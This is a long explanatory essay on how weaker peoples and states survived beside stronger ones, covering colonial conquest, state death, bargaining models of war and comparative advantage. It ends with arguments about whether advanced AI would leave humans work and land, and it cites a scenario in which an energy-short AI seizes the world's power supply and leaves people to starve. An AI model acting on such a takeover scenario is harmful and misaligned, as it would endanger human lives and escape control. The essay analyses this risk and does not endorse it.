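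Māori had four seats in parliament from 1867, which gave them a lasting voice but too few votes to stop the land sales. The Treaty of Waitangi had little legal force for more than a century. Since 1975, after years of Māori protest, a permanent tribunal has investigated the Crown's breaches of the treaty, and governments have returned some land and paid compensation. Māori were subjugated but have since regained some control.

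### Tropical Africa before and after quinine

The Portuguese were trading on the West African coast in the fifteenth century, but four hundred years later Europeans still held little more than coastal posts there. They wanted gold, ivory and above all slaves, whom they mostly bought from African rulers and merchants. Ships carried about 12.5 million captives towards the Americas. This trade gave Europeans a reason to leave their African partners in charge, while the people those partners sold suffered terribly.

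African states could defend the interior. In 1824 the Asante, in what is now Ghana, defeated a British force and killed the governor who led it. Disease was an even greater obstacle to Europeans. *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, 2001) reports that 72 per cent of the Sierra Leone Company's European settlers died in its first year, 1792–93. On the explorer Mungo Park's 1805 expedition from the Gambia to the Niger, 87 per cent of the Europeans died on the way, and the rest died before the expedition ended. Malaria and yellow fever were much less dangerous to local adults, who had usually acquired immunity in childhood.

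Quinine, a drug from the bark of the cinchona tree, reduced the danger from malaria. In 1854 the European crew of a British steamship took quinine every day during four months on the Niger, and none of them died of fever. Steamships could also carry soldiers and supplies far inland. By the 1890s Europeans had machine guns, and at Omdurman in Sudan in 1898 a British-led army killed about 10,000 people and lost about 50 of its own. Disease remained a serious threat, but it no longer prevented conquest. Malaria killed thousands of French soldiers in Madagascar in 1895, but France still took the island.

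Europeans also recruited many of their soldiers in Africa, often from peoples with grievances against the state under attack. Rivalry between empires had helped Native traders around Hudson Bay, but in Africa the empires cooperated against the weaker side. At Berlin in 1884–85 they set rules for claiming territory, and in 1890 they agreed to restrict sales of modern guns to Africans. Ethiopia, which bought rifles from several European countries, defeated an Italian army in 1896 and stayed independent.

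Few of the conquerors wanted to farm tropical land themselves. They wanted palm oil, rubber, minerals and taxes, and they needed Africans to supply them. In the Congo, which King Leopold II of Belgium ruled as his private property, his agents took hostages and burned villages to make people gather rubber. Many historians estimate that killing, hunger, disease and falling births reduced the population by millions, although nobody has a reliable count from before his rule. Missionaries' photographs of mutilated villagers helped start a campaign against his rule in Britain and America, and the Belgian state took over the colony in 1908. Acemoglu and colleagues cite an estimate that taxes in the Congo still took nearly 60 per cent of Africans' income in the 1920s and 1930s.

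### Settler mortality and the kind of colony

Acemoglu and colleagues studied whether secure property rights make countries richer. Comparing rich and poor countries cannot answer this alone, because rich countries can also afford better institutions. The researchers needed a factor that had shaped institutions long ago but had no other effect on incomes now, and they chose the death rates of European soldiers, sailors and bishops in 64 former colonies.

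1. Where Europeans died quickly, few of them settled.
2. Where they settled in large numbers, they demanded property rights and limits on government for themselves. Elsewhere, colonial powers built governments designed to extract wealth.
3. These institutions outlasted colonial rule and still affect incomes.

The statistical method, two-stage least squares, first uses settler mortality alone to predict how well each country protects property today, then compares incomes with those predictions. Mortality accounted for 27 per cent of the variation in property protection. The resulting estimate suggests that raising Nigeria's institutions to Chile's level could in the long run increase Nigerian incomes as much as sevenfold.

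The first step matters most for displacement. The table groups the 64 countries by annual deaths in a force of 1,000 Europeans.

| Deaths per 1,000 a year | Countries | Average European share of population in 1900 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 65.4 | 14 | 32% |
| 65.4 to 78 | 18 | 26% |
| 78.1 to 279 | 17 | 8% |
| 280 or more | 15 | 0.5% |

In a regression on a slightly larger group of countries, a tenfold rise in mortality was associated with a European share about 25 percentage points lower. One exception was the Caribbean, where many Europeans moved despite high death rates because incomes were very high.

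In a comment on *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development*, the economist David Albouy (2012) disputes the paper's mortality data. He points out that 36 of its 64 countries have death rates borrowed from other countries, often on mistaken or conflicting evidence. The paper also mixes rates for labourers, bishops and soldiers, some of whom were on campaign and so more likely to die, in ways that favour its conclusion. When Albouy corrected for these problems, the link between mortality and property rights was no longer robust.

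Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2012) reply that Albouy discards almost 60 per cent of their sample, including all of Latin America, and labels campaigns inconsistently. They report that limiting the influence of extreme death rates strengthens their result. Auer (2007), in another paper titled *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development*, had tried to avoid the dispute by predicting mortality from geography. The dispute was still going on when the three won the 2024 Nobel prize in economics. *Controversy over recently honored claims* (2024) relays an economist's complaint that the data also fit many other theories.

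Albouy's criticism weakens the conclusion about modern incomes more than the claim that disease kept settlers out of tropical Africa, which has plenty of direct evidence. The British knew the death rates at the time. In a passage that Acemoglu and colleagues quote, the army statistician Alexander Tulloch wrote in 1847 that military death returns marked boundaries that people seeking wealth should not cross. In 1785 a committee rejected an island in the Gambia River as a place for convicts because too many would die, and the government sent them to Australia instead.

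Deaths among local people are as much a part of the explanation as deaths among settlers. In Australia, New Zealand and much of the Americas, local people had no immunity to diseases that Europeans carried, so epidemics depopulated many of the places where settlers could live. In West Africa, local people had immunity to diseases that killed Europeans.

### When usefulness protected people

The historian Patrick Wolfe distinguishes colonies that depended on native labour from those where settlers wanted native land. Wolfe (2013) writes that colonists generally begin by trying to persuade local people to work for them, but that few industries continue to need local workers. In *Settler colonialism and the elimination of the native*, Wolfe (2006) argues that settlers then try to dissolve native societies and build their own on the same land. He treats this process as distinct from genocide,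 though it can lead to it.

Economic usefulness to Europeans protected some weaker groups for a time. Cree trappers could supply furs more cheaply than Englishmen could, so the Hudson's Bay Company left them in place. Such an advantage did not protect Cherokee farmers once planters wanted their land, and the Waikato tribes lost their wheat fields to the settlers they had been feeding. In Tasmania, convicts did the work, so the palawa, the island's Aboriginal people, had no comparable period of protection.

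But trade could also attract conquerors. Acemoglu and colleagues cite the historian Michael Crowder's observation that Nigeria, Britain's largest West African colony, was where British traders had been most active. Settlers did not want most of that land. Trading firms wanted to deal with producers without African middlemen, and Britain wanted to keep France and Germany out.

The need for labour did not always keep people alive. The Spanish needed the Taíno of Hispaniola to mine gold, but forced labour, hunger and disease reduced them from perhaps several hundred thousand in 1492 to fewer than 30,000 by 1514. The colonists then brought in more captives from other islands and from Africa. In the Andes, where the Spanish also relied on forced labour in the mines, millions of people still speak Quechua, the main language of the Inca empire. The Andean population was already much larger, and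 the Spanish could not easily replace it. Usefulness seems to protect a group better when the stronger side has no substitute for it, and even then it may mean only survival under harsh rule.

A few peoples kept land that settlers wanted. The Basotho of southern Africa lost much of their best farmland to Boer settlers in the 1850s and 1860s. Their king, Moshoeshoe, had bought guns and horses, held the mountains and sought British protection with the help of French missionaries. Britain annexed the country, now Lesotho, in 1868. The neighbouring Cape Colony later took over its government. When the Cape tried to disarm the Basotho in 1880, they fought until it gave up, and Britain resumed direct control.

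Three Tswana chiefs, from what is now Botswana, used British public opinion to protect their land. In 1895 Britain planned to hand their territory to the mining magnate Cecil Rhodes's company, which wanted land for settlers and a railway. The chiefs toured Britain with a missionary and spoke to church and temperance audiences, many of whom then wrote to the government. The government agreed to keep most of the chiefs' land under the Crown in return for a strip for the railway. The chiefs were also lucky. Weeks later, Rhodes's men launched a failed invasion of the neighbouring Boer republic from the border country, and the scandal ended the company's hopes of ruling the rest of the chiefs' territory.

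## Weak states beside strong ones

When Italy and Germany unified in the nineteenth century, Tuscany and Hanover disappeared as independent states, but the Tuscans and Hanoverians stayed where they were. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal calls this "state death", which she defines as a state's formal loss of control over its foreign policy to another state. The definition covers only independence, so the people of a dead state may live on under good or bad government.

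### How often states have died

In *The Return of Conquest?* (2022), Fazal writes that a state disappeared every three years on average between 1816 and 1945. The world then had roughly 65 states at a time, about a third as many as now, so each state's yearly risk was about 0.5 per cent. At that rate, a state had a 52 per cent chance of lasting from 1816 to 1945. This fits Fazal's statement in *State Death* that nearly half the states of 1816 no longer exist.

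Knowt's *State Death in the International System*, a set of student notes on Fazal's 2004 paper of the same name, reports that 50 of the 202 states in her data for 1816 to 2003 died, most of them by violence. Many of the 202 became independent after 1945, when the danger had fallen, which lowers the share. At the earlier rate, a world of nearly 200 states would lose about one a year, but the conquest of whole states has almost stopped. North Vietnam took over South Vietnam in 1975, but when Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, an American-led coalition drove it out within seven months.

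Older lists of states relied on European diplomatic recognition, so they left out much of Africa and Asia. Charles Butcher and Ryan Griffiths also counted non-Western states. Asian Review of Books' *Before Colonization* reports that their total falls from 1816–20, when the count begins. Many of the states that lost their independence, including Korea and Cambodia, later regained it.

Weakness is a poor predictor of whether a state will die. According to the student notes, Fazal found a weak link between power and survival. Lemke (2025), in *How States Die*, uses a different definition of a state and finds that states that win conflicts do not tend to survive longer. Location seems to matter more. Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, argues that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, are especially vulnerable. Each rival fears that the other will seize the buffer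 and gain an advantage, and neither can credibly promise to leave it alone. Poland lay between Germany and the Soviet Union, which divided it in 1939. Valeriano and Van Benthuysen (2012), in *When States Die*, examine other ways that geography and territory can lead to state death.

### Why conquest declined after 1945

Fazal attributes the decline to a norm against conquest, a shared rule that the United States has backed with its power. The war over Kuwait strengthened the norm by showing that a conqueror might have to give back what it took.

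Other explanations fit the timing too. Nuclear weapons made war between the great powers and their allies far more dangerous. Nationalism made conquered peoples harder to rule, and trade let rich countries get raw materials without governing the places that produced them. But nuclear weapons do not explain why so many weak states without a nuclear ally have survived, and trade did not stop Iraq from wanting Kuwait's oil. The norm explains these cases better, although several causes probably worked together.

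The norm has also restrained some kinds of aggression more than others. In *Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020), Dan Altman argues that states still seize land but usually take small areas, often with few people or no garrison, that the victim may not think worth a war. Strong states have replaced foreign governments without annexing the country, as the Soviet Union did in Hungary in 1956. Hungary remained a state by Fazal's definition but was hardly free to govern itself.

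When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Fazal's *Putin is breaking 70 years of norms by invading Ukraine* warned that the norm against conquest might not survive if the world accepted the annexation of the whole country. Russia failed to take Kyiv, but that September it declared four Ukrainian regions part of Russia, in addition to Crimea. The United Nations General Assembly condemned this by 143 votes to 5. By March 2025, in *Conquests Are Back*, Fazal described the norm as crumbling. Her book had warned that violent state death might return if American power or preferences changed. In January 2025 Donald Trump, shortly before returning to the presidency, declined to rule out using force to acquire Greenland. Weak states that rely on a powerful outsider to deter conquest are vulnerable if the outsider loses interest or wants land itself.

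### The bargaining model of war

Even when conquest was common, before 1945, strong states left many weaker ones in place. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) offers a general reason. Both sides lose something by fighting, so both would gain by agreeing in advance to divide what is in dispute in a way that reflects their chances of winning.

Suppose that states A and B are disputing a prize worth 1. A peaceful agreement gives A a share x and B the rest. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p, and the war costs A and B the amounts c_A and c_B. On average, fighting is worth:

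A: p − c_A

B: 1 − p − c_B

A prefers peace if x is greater than p − c_A. B prefers peace if 1 − x is greater than 1 − p − c_B, or equivalently, if x is less than p + c_B. Both sides therefore prefer any division between p − c_A and p + c_B to war. This is the bargaining range, and its width is the sum of the two sides' costs.

In Fearon's example, two sides dispute $100, each has an even chance of winning, and a war costs each side $20. Fighting is worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each side more than $30.

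The model assumes that there is a true probability of victory, even if the two sides estimate it differently. It also assumes that neither side likes gambling for its own sake, and that they can divide the prize finely or make up the difference with money or other concessions. Fearon considers the last assumption reasonable because states have often bought and sold land, and because most disputes involve several issues, so each side can give way on one in return for another.

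In a much more unequal pair, the strong side has a 0.95 probability of winning a prize worth 100, and war costs the strong side 3 and the weak side 10. For the strong side, war is worth 95 − 3 = 92, so it accepts any peace that gives it at least 92. For the weak side, war is worth 5 − 10 = −5, so it would rather surrender everything than fight. The weak side therefore keeps between 0 and 8.

| Strong side's chance of winning | Least the strong side accepts | What the weak side can keep |
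|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47 | 40 to 53 |
| 75% | 72 | 15 to 28 |
| 95% | 92 | 0 to 8 |
| 99% | 96 | 0 to 4 |
| 100% | 97 | 0 to 3 |

The weak side can keep at most 100(1 − p) + 3. The first term comes from its chance of winning and shrinks to zero as the strong side's victory becomes certain, leaving only the 3, which is the strong side's cost of fighting. The weak side's own cost lowers the worst terms it will accept and gives it no protection. If the strong side can make a final offer and refuse any counteroffer, the weak side gets nothing in the last three rows, even though both sides avoid war.

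The model measures costs relative to the value of the prize. If the same land were worth only 10 to the strong side, and victory were certain but still cost 3, the weak side could keep up to 30 per cent of it. If the land were worth less than 3, conquest would not be worthwhile. A weak state is therefore safer if it is expensive to conquer or has little that its neighbour wants.

### Korea under Ming and Qing China

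Korea governed itself for centuries beside a stronger China. Its kings sent tribute to China's Ming emperors, who formally approved each new king but left him to govern the country. When Japan invaded Korea in 1592, a Ming army came to help.

The Manchus, who later conquered China as the Qing dynasty, invaded Korea in 1627 and again in 1636. King Injo surrendered early in 1637. He knelt before the Manchu ruler, touched his head to the ground nine times and handed over two of his sons as hostages. He also had to break with Ming China and pay a heavy tribute. But he kept his throne, and Korean officials went on governing under Korean law. The Manchus needed their soldiers for the war against the Ming, and occupying a mountainous country would have required many of them. Once they controlled China, they gradually reduced the tribute.

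This arrangement lasted for almost 250 years with little Chinese interference in Korea's internal affairs. Korea also managed its own relations with Japan, so it kept some control of its foreign policy. In the 1880s China began to interfere much more, to keep Japan out. Japan defeated China in 1895, made Korea a protectorate in 1905 and annexed it in 1910. Korea had survived for centuries beside a much stronger China, but it lost its independence when Japan overtook China.

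### Why states fight despite the costs

Even if a better peace is always available, wars can happen because the two sides disagree about who would win. In Fearon's $100 example, if each side were certain of victory, each would value war at $80 and refuse less, so no division could satisfy both. In 1904 Russia's leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at about even. Japan could not easily correct the Russians. They had no reason to believe a Japanese boast, since any state may exaggerate its strength to get better terms, and explaining the plan of attack would have spoiled it.

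A weak state may also fight a war it expects to lose, to show that it is hard to subdue. Fearon gives the Finns and the Chechens as possible examples.

In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) argues that such uncertainty explains why some wars begin better than it explains how long they last, because after a few years of fighting each side usually knows what the other can do. It also does not explain well Britain's decision to go to war in 1939, since British leaders became more willing to fight as they grew more certain of what Hitler wanted. Powell gives more importance to the commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side will later be able and tempted to break it.

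Suppose that a rising state has a probability p of winning now and p + Δ from next year onwards, and that war would permanently destroy a fraction d of the prize. The two sides divide the prize again every year. Next year the rising state will demand at least (p + Δ)(1 − d), because it could get that much by fighting. The declining state compares two totals:

Fight now: (1 − p)(1 − d) / (1 − δ)

Wait: 1 + δ[1 − (p + Δ)(1 − d)] / (1 − δ)

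Here δ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a party values next year's gain relative to this year's. The 1 at the start of the second line is the whole prize for this year, the most the rising state can offer as a bribe.

Suppose the rising state has a 0.3 chance of winning a war now (p), war destroys a tenth of what is at stake (d), and the discount factor (δ) is 0.9. Fighting now is then worth 6.3 to the declining state. If its rival's chance of winning will rise to 0.4, waiting is worth 6.76, so it keeps the peace. If that chance will rise to 0.6, waiting is worth only 5.14, so it attacks. The rising state would promise to limit its future demands, but nobody can hold it to that promise. If both states are very patient, the declining state attacks when Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the rise in its rival's chance of winning. With d at 0.1, a rise of more than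 about 11 percentage points is enough.

The declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later, as Fearon puts it, even if it does not expect an attack. German leaders accepted a serious risk of war in 1914 partly because Russia was growing stronger, and a stronger Russia could have pushed Germany's ally Austria-Hungary out of the Balkans without invading anyone.

By this reasoning, a large but stable gap is less dangerous than a rapidly changing one. A weak state with no prospect of catching up gives its neighbour no reason to strike early. But if the strong side is still gaining, the weak side may fight while it has some chance. In the unequal example above, the weak side can keep up to 8 today but only 3 once the strong side is certain to win, and the strong side cannot bind itself to today's terms. Proposals for bargains with AI systems face the same difficulty.

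Powell adds that a strong state may attack because deterrence is expensive. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. In the unequal example, suppose the strong side would have to spend a total of 5 guarding against the weak side for as long as the weak side survived, and victory would save this expense. The strong side would then let the weak side keep at most 3 instead of 8. If guarding cost more than 8, the strong side would prefer war to any peace. A weak state that can do some harm may therefore be less safe than a harmless one, unless it can do enough harm to make conquest not worthwhile.

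### Concessions and the survival of Siam

Giving up land can make the next demand harder to resist. In the autumn of 1939 the Soviet Union demanded small islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have considered necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more. They lost the war that followed and about a tenth of their territory, but remained independent. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania agreed to let in Soviet garrisons that autumn, and the Soviet Union annexed all three the next year.

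Concessions do not always lead to such a collapse. In a later model that Powell describes, Fearon found that a state can give up territory piece by piece without war if each piece changes the balance of power only slightly. The danger comes from giving up something like a mountain pass, which suddenly makes the rest much easier to take.

Siam, now Thailand, gave up a great deal of land and survived. It lay between British Burma and Malaya on one side and French Indochina on the other, so by Fazal's reasoning it was in a very dangerous position. In 1893 French gunboats forced their way up the river to Bangkok, and Siam surrendered its claims east of the Mekong. Between 1867 and 1909, it gave up what is now Laos, Cambodia and four states of Malaysia, about 450,000 square kilometres in all. Thailand today covers 513,000. But local princes had ruled much of the lost land and paid tribute to Bangkok,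 so losing it damaged Siam's core less than the area suggests.

Britain handled most of Siam's foreign trade and did not want a French army next to its colonies. It would not fight for Laos, but in 1896 it agreed with France that neither would send troops into Siam's central river basin without the other's consent. Each empire could punish the other for breaking this promise, which made it more credible than a promise to Siam alone. The basin survived as a buffer because both rivals preferred it to a shared border and had time to respond if the other moved.

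Siam's own government also helped keep the country independent. King Chulalongkorn hired advisers from several countries, so that none of them dominated his court, and replaced many hereditary local rulers with salaried officials. This gave the Europeans fewer excuses to intervene to restore order. Still, earlier treaties had capped Siam's import duties at 3 per cent and exempted many foreigners from its courts, and Siam did not fully escape these limits until the late 1930s.

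### Why the weaker side may fight harder

The bargaining model takes the probability of victory as given, but states can change it by deciding how much to spend on fighting. In *The Dark Side of the Force*, the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguishes making a living by producing and trading goods from making a living by taking what others have produced. His "paradox of power" is that poorer sides often improve their position relative to richer ones because they put a larger share of their resources into fighting.

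Suppose that each side divides its resources between production and fighting. Everything they produce goes into a common pool, and side 1's share of the pool is

p₁ = F₁ᵐ / (F₁ᵐ + F₂ᵐ)

where F₁ and F₂ are the amounts they spend on fighting. The exponent m measures how decisive the conflict is. If one side spends twice as much as the other, it gets twice as large a share when m is 1, and sixteen times as large a share when m is 4.

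*Economics of Conflict* (2006), an overview by Michelle Garfinkel and Stergios Skaperdas, models two sides that are equally productive, neither of which puts everything into fighting. Each side puts in m/(m + 1) times their average resources. If they have 100 and 50 and m is 1, each puts 37.5 into fighting, which is 37.5 per cent of the richer side's resources and 75 per cent of the poorer side's. The poorer side puts in a larger share because it has little output of its own to lose by fighting and a lot of its rival's to gain. They produce 75 between them and split it equally, so the poorer side starts with a third of the resources and ends with half of the output.

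This equality requires the poorer side to have more than m/(m + 2) of what the richer side has, which is a third when m is 1 and two-thirds when m is 4. Below that point, the poorer side puts everything into fighting and still cannot match its rival. If the two sides have 100 and 20 and m is 1, the richer side puts 29 into fighting and the poorer side all 20. The poorer side then gets 41 per cent of the output, although it started with only 17 per cent of the resources. If m is 4, the richer side puts in about 33, and the poorer side gets only 12 per cent of the output.

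Experiments broadly support the model. Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998), in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?*, had 279 people play such games. Most choices were close to the model's selfish solution, though some players cooperated, especially those who kept the same partner. In *The Paradox of Power*, the same researchers report that the richer side gained ground only when conflict was decisive enough.

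Greater productivity can even reduce a side's power, because the more productive side gives up more output for every soldier it trains. If one side produces four times as much from the same resources and m is 1, *Economics of Conflict* implies that the less productive side spends twice as much on fighting and takes two-thirds of the pool. But this assumes that both sides are equally good at turning resources into fighting power, which may not be true if one has much better technology.

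The paradox held in Ethiopia's first war with Italy but not in its second. In 1889 Emperor Menelik II signed a treaty whose Italian text required him to conduct foreign relations through Italy, which would have ended Ethiopia's independence by Fazal's definition. The Amharic text only allowed him to do so, and he rejected the Italian reading. Italy was much richer, but it lost at Adwa in March 1896, where it had fewer than 18,000 soldiers, many of them Eritrean, against about 100,000 Ethiopians. At least 6,000 of Italy's soldiers died. Riots broke out in Italy, the government fell, and its successor recognised Ethiopia's independence, although Italy kept Eritrea. Meanwhile, Menelik used his advantage in rifles to conquer peoples to his south.

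Italy invaded again in 1935, this time with several hundred thousand soldiers, aircraft and mustard gas. Ethiopia again mobilised widely but had few modern weapons and almost no aircraft. The League of Nations imposed sanctions on Italy but left out oil. Italian troops entered Addis Ababa in May 1936 and held it until 1941, when British and Ethiopian forces drove them out and the emperor returned.

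## Horses, ants and the limits of gains from trade

A strong group may spare a weak one because it profits from their trade, as the Hudson's Bay Company did with Cree trappers. The law of comparative advantage, a general result in economics, seems to extend this to a capability gap of any size, and some writers on AI use it to argue that people could always find paid work.

### Comparative advantage

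A party has a comparative advantage in making something if it gives up less of other goods to make it than its trading partner would, even if the partner is better at making everything. The English economist David Ricardo explained the idea in 1817 with an example about cloth and wine. As *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* recounts, Portugal was better at making both, needing 90 hours of work for a unit of cloth and 80 for a unit of wine, while England needed 100 and 120. Without trade, one unit of each took England 220 hours and Portugal 170. If England makes only cloth, Portugal makes only wine and they swap one unit for one, England gets both goods for 200 hours and Portugal for 160.

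The result also holds for a much larger gap, such as this one between a machine and a human.

| | Designs per hour | Parts per hour | Designs forgone to make one part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Human | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |

The machine is a thousand times better than the human at making designs and ten times better at making parts. Both sides gain from trading at any price between 0.1 and 10 designs per part. At a price of 5, the human spends an hour making 10 parts and sells them for 50 designs, when an hour of designing would have produced one. The machine makes those 50 designs in three minutes, while making the 10 parts itself would have taken six minutes.

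If the machine became ten times faster at both tasks, both would still gain by trading at the same price. But the trade would save the machine only 18 seconds for each hour the human worked. If the machine spent longer than that giving instructions and checking the parts, it would do better to make its own. The law guarantees some gain before that time is counted, but not a gain of any particular size.

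### What changes when machines can be copied

Now suppose that anyone can run another copy of the original machine for 2 units of energy an hour. A copy can make the 10 parts a human makes in an hour in a tenth of that time, using 0.2 units. Nobody will pay the human more than 0.2 units an hour, because a copy does the same work for that amount. If the food, shelter and other goods the human needs to stay alive take 1 unit for every hour worked, the wage covers at most a fifth of them.

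The human still has a comparative advantage in parts, and the terms of trade have improved. Making a part now takes 0.02 units of energy and a design 0.002, so an hour of the human's work buys 100 designs instead of 50. But the human needs food, and selling all 100 designs would bring in only 0.2 units of energy. Better machines make this worse, since halving their energy use would halve the most energy anyone would give the human for an hour's work.

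The reassuring version rests on three assumptions that no longer hold. One is that the supply of the stronger party is fixed. If there is only one machine, every hour it spends making parts is an hour it can't spend on designs, so its owner will pay someone else well to make the parts. When copies are cheap, the owner can run a second machine instead.

Ricardo's example also assumes that workers survive however little they earn. It includes the hours English and Portuguese workers need to make cloth and wine, but not the food they need to live. It can therefore show that a worker is better off trading even if the worker would starve with or without trade.

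The remaining assumption is secure property, because the law compares trading with being left alone, which has to be possible. A human with a plot of land that yields 1 unit of energy an hour could ignore the machines and live as before. If solar panels on that plot would yield 3 units for the machines, the human could rent it out for more than their labour would earn in the same time. But if the machines' owners can take the plot without paying, they have no reason to offer rent, and the human's labour is worth too little to deter them.

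### American working horses

Horses are the standard example of workers whose comparative advantage failed to protect them. For most of the nineteenth century, though, new machines created more work for them. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* describes how the railway cut the number of daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester from twenty-nine in early 1830 to one by 1833. But railways needed horses to carry goods and passengers to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

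The internal combustion engine could eventually do nearly everything a working horse did. The United States had more than 25 million horses and mules in 1920 and just over 3 million in 1960, according to Cowboy Way's *Horse and Mule Population In The USA*. Southeast AgNet (2026) reports from census figures that the number of tractors rose from about 246,000 in 1920 to 4.69 million in 1954, when farms had only about 4.1 million horses and mules left. The average price of a farm horse also fell, from $105.85 in 1910–14 to $84.40 in January 1939, according to a contemporary account reproduced in *1938* (2013).

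The change took decades because early tractors were poor substitutes. In a 1915 sales booklet, a tractor maker said that farmers would always have to keep some horses for light jobs. In 1940, most American farms still had horses or mules and no tractor, and only 5 per cent had a tractor and no draft animals.

*Learning (more) from horse employment history* explains the outcome with the example of a farmer who has one horse, one tractor and three acres to plough each day. In a day, the horse can plough 1 acre or haul 5 ton-miles of goods (one ton-mile is a ton carried one mile). The tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The horse has a comparative advantage in ploughing because it gives up 5 ton-miles of hauling for each acre it ploughs, while the tractor gives up 10. If the horse ploughs one of the three acres, the tractor can haul another 10 ton-miles for paying customers. But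 the farmer will keep the horse only if that extra hauling brings in more than the horse's upkeep.

As tractors spread, the price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930. Cheaper feed slowed the horses' decline but did not stop it, probably because horses also needed stables, veterinary care and much of the farmer's time. Those costs did not fall in the same way. In towns, stables also took up land that had become valuable for other purposes.

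Few of the displaced horses went straight to slaughter. About 314,000 horses and mules disappeared from American farms in 1940, and federally inspected meat plants took only 19,000 of them, or 6 per cent. The share rose later but never reached half. Many farmers kept their old animals out of affection after buying a tractor, and the population shrank largely because farmers did not replace the animals that died. A group can therefore lose most of its members without a campaign to destroy it.

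Horses did not disappear either. Kentucky Equine Research's *Changes in the Horse Industry* dates the low point for horses, mules and donkeys to the 1970s and describes a slow recovery since. Most of the work that remains, such as racing and giving pony rides, requires an actual horse.

In the 1960s the economist Wassily Leontief warned that machines might displace human workers as they had displaced horses. American unemployment passed 10 per cent in 1982, which seemed to support him, but the rate then fell and has generally stayed well below that level. Until recently, machines replaced people at some tasks and created others, as railways did for horses. The comparison becomes more worrying if AI can do nearly everything people do. Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, lists the comparison among the most common objections to his view that such an AI would not make human labour worthless.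 The evidence so far is mixed. Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, cites payroll data in which employment among young workers has fallen in the jobs most exposed to AI.

Unlike people, horses owned nothing, could not vote and had no say in how many foals they had, so once their labour was worth less than their upkeep, their fate depended on their owners. Their decline is good evidence that labour can lose its value, but weak evidence about what then happens to workers who have savings and political rights.

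### Yudkowsky on horses and land

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the example of horses to argue against people who think comparative advantage will protect humanity. He writes that Ricardo's law does not imply that horses will escape the glue factory once cars arrive. The law assumes that everyone's labour continues to exist, but it is not always profitable to give a horse enough hay to live on.

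His other example is the land that Europeans took from Native Americans. Europeans could have traded peacefully with them and left them their land, but their labour "wasn't necessarily more profitable than the land they lived on". He applies the same reasoning to the sunlight that falls on Earth, which a superintelligence might put to more profitable use than people could.

Horses and the Cherokee were displaced for different reasons. Horses' work stopped covering their upkeep, and they had no property to fall back on, so higher productivity might have saved them. The Cherokee could feed themselves without working for anyone, but they held land that others wanted and could take. Higher productivity would have done little for them unless they could also have deterred others from taking their land.

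Yudkowsky is right that the law of comparative advantage cannot rule out either outcome, but that doesn't mean either will happen. People's ability to earn a living from work alongside advanced AI depends on which resources are scarce, and they can live off their property only if they keep ownership of it.

### Scarce computing power

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics writer Noah Smith accepts that AI may become better than people at every task, but argues that people could still have well-paid jobs. He reasons that AI needs computing power, which will always be limited, and that human brains and muscles use none.

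In Smith's example, an AI using a certain amount of compute can produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces only $200 an hour. It still makes sense for the human to see the patient, because using the AI would mean giving up $2,000 of engineering. Smith adds that the human keeps this comparative advantage as AI gets cheaper, because cheaper AI makes society richer, which raises demand for AI and therefore the value of its best uses.

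This depends on how easily companies can add compute. If they could supply the same amount for $500, running AI doctors as well as AI engineers would be profitable. That $500 would then buy as much doctoring as a human does in five hours, so the human could charge at most $100 an hour. The same limit kept the wage at 0.2 units in the example with parts.

Smith recognises that people and AI both need energy and land, and that AI's owners might bid up the price of energy until most people could not afford food. But he thinks AI may remain limited by chips rather than energy, since the cost of a chip factory has tended to double every four years for reasons that have little to do with energy. He also expects governments to step in before people starve, and favours limits on the land and energy that data centres can use.

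In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein reach a similar conclusion about an AI that acts for itself. They imagine one whose only goal is to discover prime numbers, and that is better than people at everything this requires. If it is short of chips, any computing it uses to steer repair robots is unavailable for finding primes. It would do better to hire people to maintain its servers and pay them with something it can produce easily, such as a vaccine formula.

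If the AI is short of energy, the conclusion reverses. In the earlier example, the 1 unit of energy that keeps a human alive for an hour of work would run a machine for half an hour. The human makes 10 parts with that unit and the machine would make 50, so the AI loses 40 parts for each hour of human work. Salib and Goldstein accept that such an AI would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and leave people to starve.

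Chips may well be the tighter limit for some time. But making them takes energy, minerals and factories, and an AI that can do all human work can also build the factories. A chip shortage is therefore likely to protect people for years or decades rather than permanently, unless something else keeps the supply down.

### Restrepo's model of wages

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo works out what would happen to wages if AI could do all economically valuable work and the supply of compute kept growing. He calls work a "bottleneck" if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it. Likely examples are producing energy, feeding people and advancing science. He calls other work "supplementary", perhaps including crafts, hospitality and live performance. In his model, AI eventually does every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too, and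 some supplementary work may be left entirely to people.

If every kind of work is a bottleneck and all workers have the same skills, total output Y is eventually

Y = A(Q + cH)

where Q is the amount of compute, H is the number of workers, c is the compute needed to replace one worker, and A is the output from each unit of compute. A worker adds as much as c units of compute would, so the wage is Ac. Labour's share of all income is

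cH / (Q + cH)

Workers receive half of all income when there is as much compute as it would take to replace everyone, and 1 per cent when there is 99 times as much. Their wage is the same in both cases, and their share falls only because the rest of the economy grows. The wage for supplementary work is also limited to the cost of the compute needed to replace it, since AI would take over the work if the wage rose any higher.

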